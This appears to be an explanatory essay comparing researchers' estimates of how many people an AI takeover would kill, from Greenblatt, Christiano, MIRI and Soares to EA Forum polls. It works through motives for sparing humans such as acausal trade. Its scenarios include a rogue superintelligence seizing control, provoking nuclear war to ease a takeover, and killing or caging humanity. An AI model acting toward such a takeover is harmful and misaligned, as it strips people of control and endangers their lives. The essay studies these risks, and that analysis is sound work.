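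In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt estimated a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which implies a 33% chance of extinction. When someone asked why the first figure was as high as 50%, he said his estimate that day was closer to a third. He later edited the comment to give a 40% chance that more than half of people would die and a 20% chance that more than 99% would.

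After publishing the 2025 notes, he again became slightly more pessimistic, raising the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25% to perhaps 35%. He said that much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction. He also estimated two motives for sparing humans separately, giving 35% to an AI caring enough for its own reasons and 75% to trade giving it enough incentive, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25) = 84%, almost the same as his original estimate. But he agreed that they are correlated. If humans, on reflection, wouldn't bother to rescue other humans, both trade and AI kindness would be less likely.

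### What happens if the motive is unlikely

Another reader shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance of an AI having even a small motive to preserve humans at no more than 10–15%. This reader gave about 1% to preferences left by training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to aliens, which adds up to only 7–12%. The figure for training was so low because the reader thought developers who could make an AI care about humans in a way that survived superintelligence would also have prevented the takeover. The reader expected a partial success to nearly always produce crude simulated humans who say "amazing work!!!" around the clock. These resemble the creatures that AI 2027 describes in offices.

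Using the reader's figure in Greenblatt's calculation, and changing as little else as possible, raises the chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people from 25% to about 80%. The chance that a small motive isn't enough does have to go back to 20%, since large motives can't be common if small ones are rare.

What happens to extinction depends on the step Greenblatt didn't explain. Expansion might kill everyone in 60% of the cases where it kills a high fraction, as in his own figures (15% out of 25%). Or it might kill everyone whenever the AI has no motive to prevent it. With his inputs the two rules give the same answer, but they come apart quickly when the motive becomes less likely:

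| Chance of at least a small motive | Extinction under the 60% rule | Extinction if no motive means everyone dies | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 38% | 54% | 66–73% |
| 15% | 52% | 86% | 80–92% |
| 10% | 54% | 91% | 82–95% |

The second rule seems closer to Greenblatt's own reasoning. If so, a single change to one input takes extinction from unlikely to very likely.

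If the takeover itself killed an average of 75% of people rather than 25%, with the chance of it killing everyone still at 5%, the average share of people who die overall would rise from 50% to about 83%, but the chance of extinction wouldn't change. Several of Greenblatt's readers expected a deadlier takeover. One thought an AI might provoke a nuclear war to make taking over easier, and Greenblatt replied that even a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

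With a patient AI that has no rivals, such as Consensus-1, how many people die depends almost entirely on motive. Greenblatt has said the AIs in the race ending could probably have worked out acausal trades before they killed the humans, so his 75% estimate for trade is more relevant to this story than to a hasty takeover by a weaker AI.

### Estimates near a half

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance at "more like a 50% than a 99%". He complained that Soares had also done a poor job of explaining why the chance wasn't 1%.

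His unconditional guesses from the same year are consistent with this. He put 22% on an AI takeover and 11% on most humans dying because of one, so he expected about half of takeovers to kill most people. He put another 9% on most humans dying for other reasons soon after powerful AI arrives, such as a more destructive war. He put 46% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building such AI, compared with 20% on most people dying.

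Another participant in that discussion put the probability of takeover at 24% and thought that many humans would live reasonable lives in about half of those scenarios. The participant suspected that the match with Christiano's estimates mostly showed how little information such numbers carry, since people who are unsure tend to say a half.

### All or almost nobody

In 2026 a LessWrong contributor answered Greenblatt with a much higher estimate, that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. The contributor thought a superintelligence would probably kill either hardly anyone or everyone, because humans who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. The contributor also argued that defences tend to limit deaths until they collapse. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic fairly low until they are overwhelmed, and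 an army can protect civilians from massacre until the enemy defeats it.

The contributor compared takeovers to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and of those that do kill someone, roughly half kill everybody on board, because few crashes have the right force to kill half the passengers. Similarly, few combinations of ability and intention would lead an AI to kill half of humanity. Another worry was that a rogue AI might be irrational. When today's models defy people, it is often because they have slipped into a delusional or malicious persona, so a rogue AI might never work out that sparing humans would take only a tiny share of the resources available in other galaxies.

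The resistance argument doesn't fit the race ending well, since nobody resists in it. The airliner argument is more persuasive, but it doesn't contradict Greenblatt, whose 35% is an average. He says the takeover could kill most people or almost no one.

The 89% depends more on what the contributor counts as a takeover. The underlying estimates are unconditional: a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If the second outcome kills half of humanity on average, the average share killed across the first two is (29 + 4)/37, or 89%. So the contributor seems to count only outcomes that kill more than 1% of people as takeovers.

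Greenblatt and Christiano think a bloodless takeover might well happen. If 20 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers in which almost nobody died, and the contributor's other views stayed the same, the average would fall to 33/57, or 58%. That is not far from Greenblatt's 50%.

### The near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares

MIRI (2024) stated in a strategy update that it expects losing control of smarter-than-human AI to result in human extinction. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described very smart systems rearranging the world for their own weird purposes, "and we die as a side effect." A critical review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, describes the book as arguing that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone is roughly guaranteed to die, and that this is about as obvious as a human losing at chess to a top program. The review gives a 2.6% probability that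 misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. That estimate isn't conditional on a takeover, so most of the disagreement between the review and the book is about whether a takeover would happen.

Even under the harsher rule, Greenblatt's calculation gives a 95% chance of extinction only if the chance of any motive to spare humans is about 5%. Soares might well put the chance that low for a motive that would keep people alive as they are. But he thinks an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, so his confidence comes partly from the fact that he does not count a distorted imitation as survival.

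Replying to Greenblatt's notes on Twitter, Soares repeated that any such care would probably be distorted. He was sceptical of assigning a probability above 50% to something as specific as an AI selling copies of people to aliens. He also welcomed what he saw as their agreement that a rogue superintelligence would ruin the future and at best leave humans as something like zoo animals.

Greenblatt's estimate depends less on how death is defined. He said that counting people uploaded without informed consent as dead wouldn't change his numbers much, because an AI that wanted to respect people's wishes would keep them physically alive. One of his readers disagreed, and gave less than a 10% chance that trade would lead to people straightforwardly surviving. The reader argued that buyers might want a pristine frozen copy of humanity, or a zoo arranged to suit other tastes, and that satisfying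 the wishes of people now alive is a very specific thing for them to want. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for humans as killing them.

### Polls that separate death from disempowerment

Surveys rarely help estimate how many people would die after a takeover because most combine extinction and disempowerment in a single question. The largest survey of AI experts did this. So did a February 2026 survey of 59 people, in which the median answer was a 25% chance of either outcome before 2100.

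*Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted in December 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, is an exception. "Doom" is the usual word for a disastrous outcome from AI, and AGI is AI that matches humans in every area. In the first poll, respondents chose the mildest outcome they would still count as doom, on a scale that ran from mass suffering, through an AI keeping a thousand people on a space station forever, to greater inequality with everyone better off. In further polls, respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and of disempowerment without such a catastrophe.

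About 80% of the 21 people who answered the first poll did not count disempowerment as doom. The median probability of mass death was 15%, from 12 responses, and the median for disempowerment without mass death was also 15%. Taken at face value, these medians make mass death about half of the bad outcomes, close to Christiano's ratio. But 12 volunteers on one forum are not a representative sample, and the question was about what happens if someone builds AGI, so the mass death figure could include catastrophes in which no AI takes over.

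### Whether the difference matters

Greenblatt doesn't think his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares should change many decisions. He wrote for Redwood Research that, on typical worldviews, people should act much the same whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, because either way humans lose control of the future, which would probably go much worse as a result. Christiano similarly thought a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths was unacceptable, and said he cared a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilization as well as about whether people die.

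This argument is convincing to anyone who thinks the loss of control is the worst part of a takeover. Someone who mainly wants their family to live has more reason to care how many people would die. If the chance of takeover is 20%, a 25% chance of dying in one means a 5% overall risk of death, while a 90% chance means 18%. Both risks are alarming, but a person might accept much greater sacrifices to avoid the larger one. The estimate also affects which precautions are worthwhile because, as Greenblatt notes, some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without preventing a takeover in the long run.

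The risk of doom people will accept can depend on how many deaths they expect after a takeover. The last of the *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked how high the probability of doom must be before developing AGI becomes unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, but one respondent said 80%, largely because they expected mild disempowerment, in which the AI would probably still help people with poverty and ageing. A critic in the comments, who expected powerless people to end up dead, replied that the question amounted to asking what share of the world's population one was willing to kill. The two could hardly have agreed on a limit while they meant such different outcomes by "doom".

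A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* also argued that Soares has a particular duty to check whether his warnings of certain death are true. The commenter pointed out that most people care far more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, whereas Soares cares most about the galaxies, and that the warnings happen to persuade people to do what he wants. If the warnings were false, they would be "deceptive rhetoric". The commenter compared this to climate activism, where activists shouldn't claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

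Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He admitted that he hadn't thought deeply about the question, because he was mostly focused on making the future of the universe wonderful, but he stood by his use of the word "death". He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, care mainly about themselves and their families.

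A MIRI employee took a similar position in 2024, after a critic doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares really put the chance of AI killing literally everyone above 75%. The employee said they would not be comfortable saying that AI is going to kill everyone if they thought humanity had even a 10% chance of getting a small future somewhere, but they considered such a future far less likely than that. They also said MIRI should change its message if the evidence changed, even if the new message was less forceful.

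The warnings are honest by that standard, since the people giving them believe them. But they can still mislead listeners about how much agreement there is. One reader of Soares's post had assumed that nearly everyone in the field thought misaligned AI would lead to extinction in more than 90% of cases, and was surprised to learn from the comments that they didn't.
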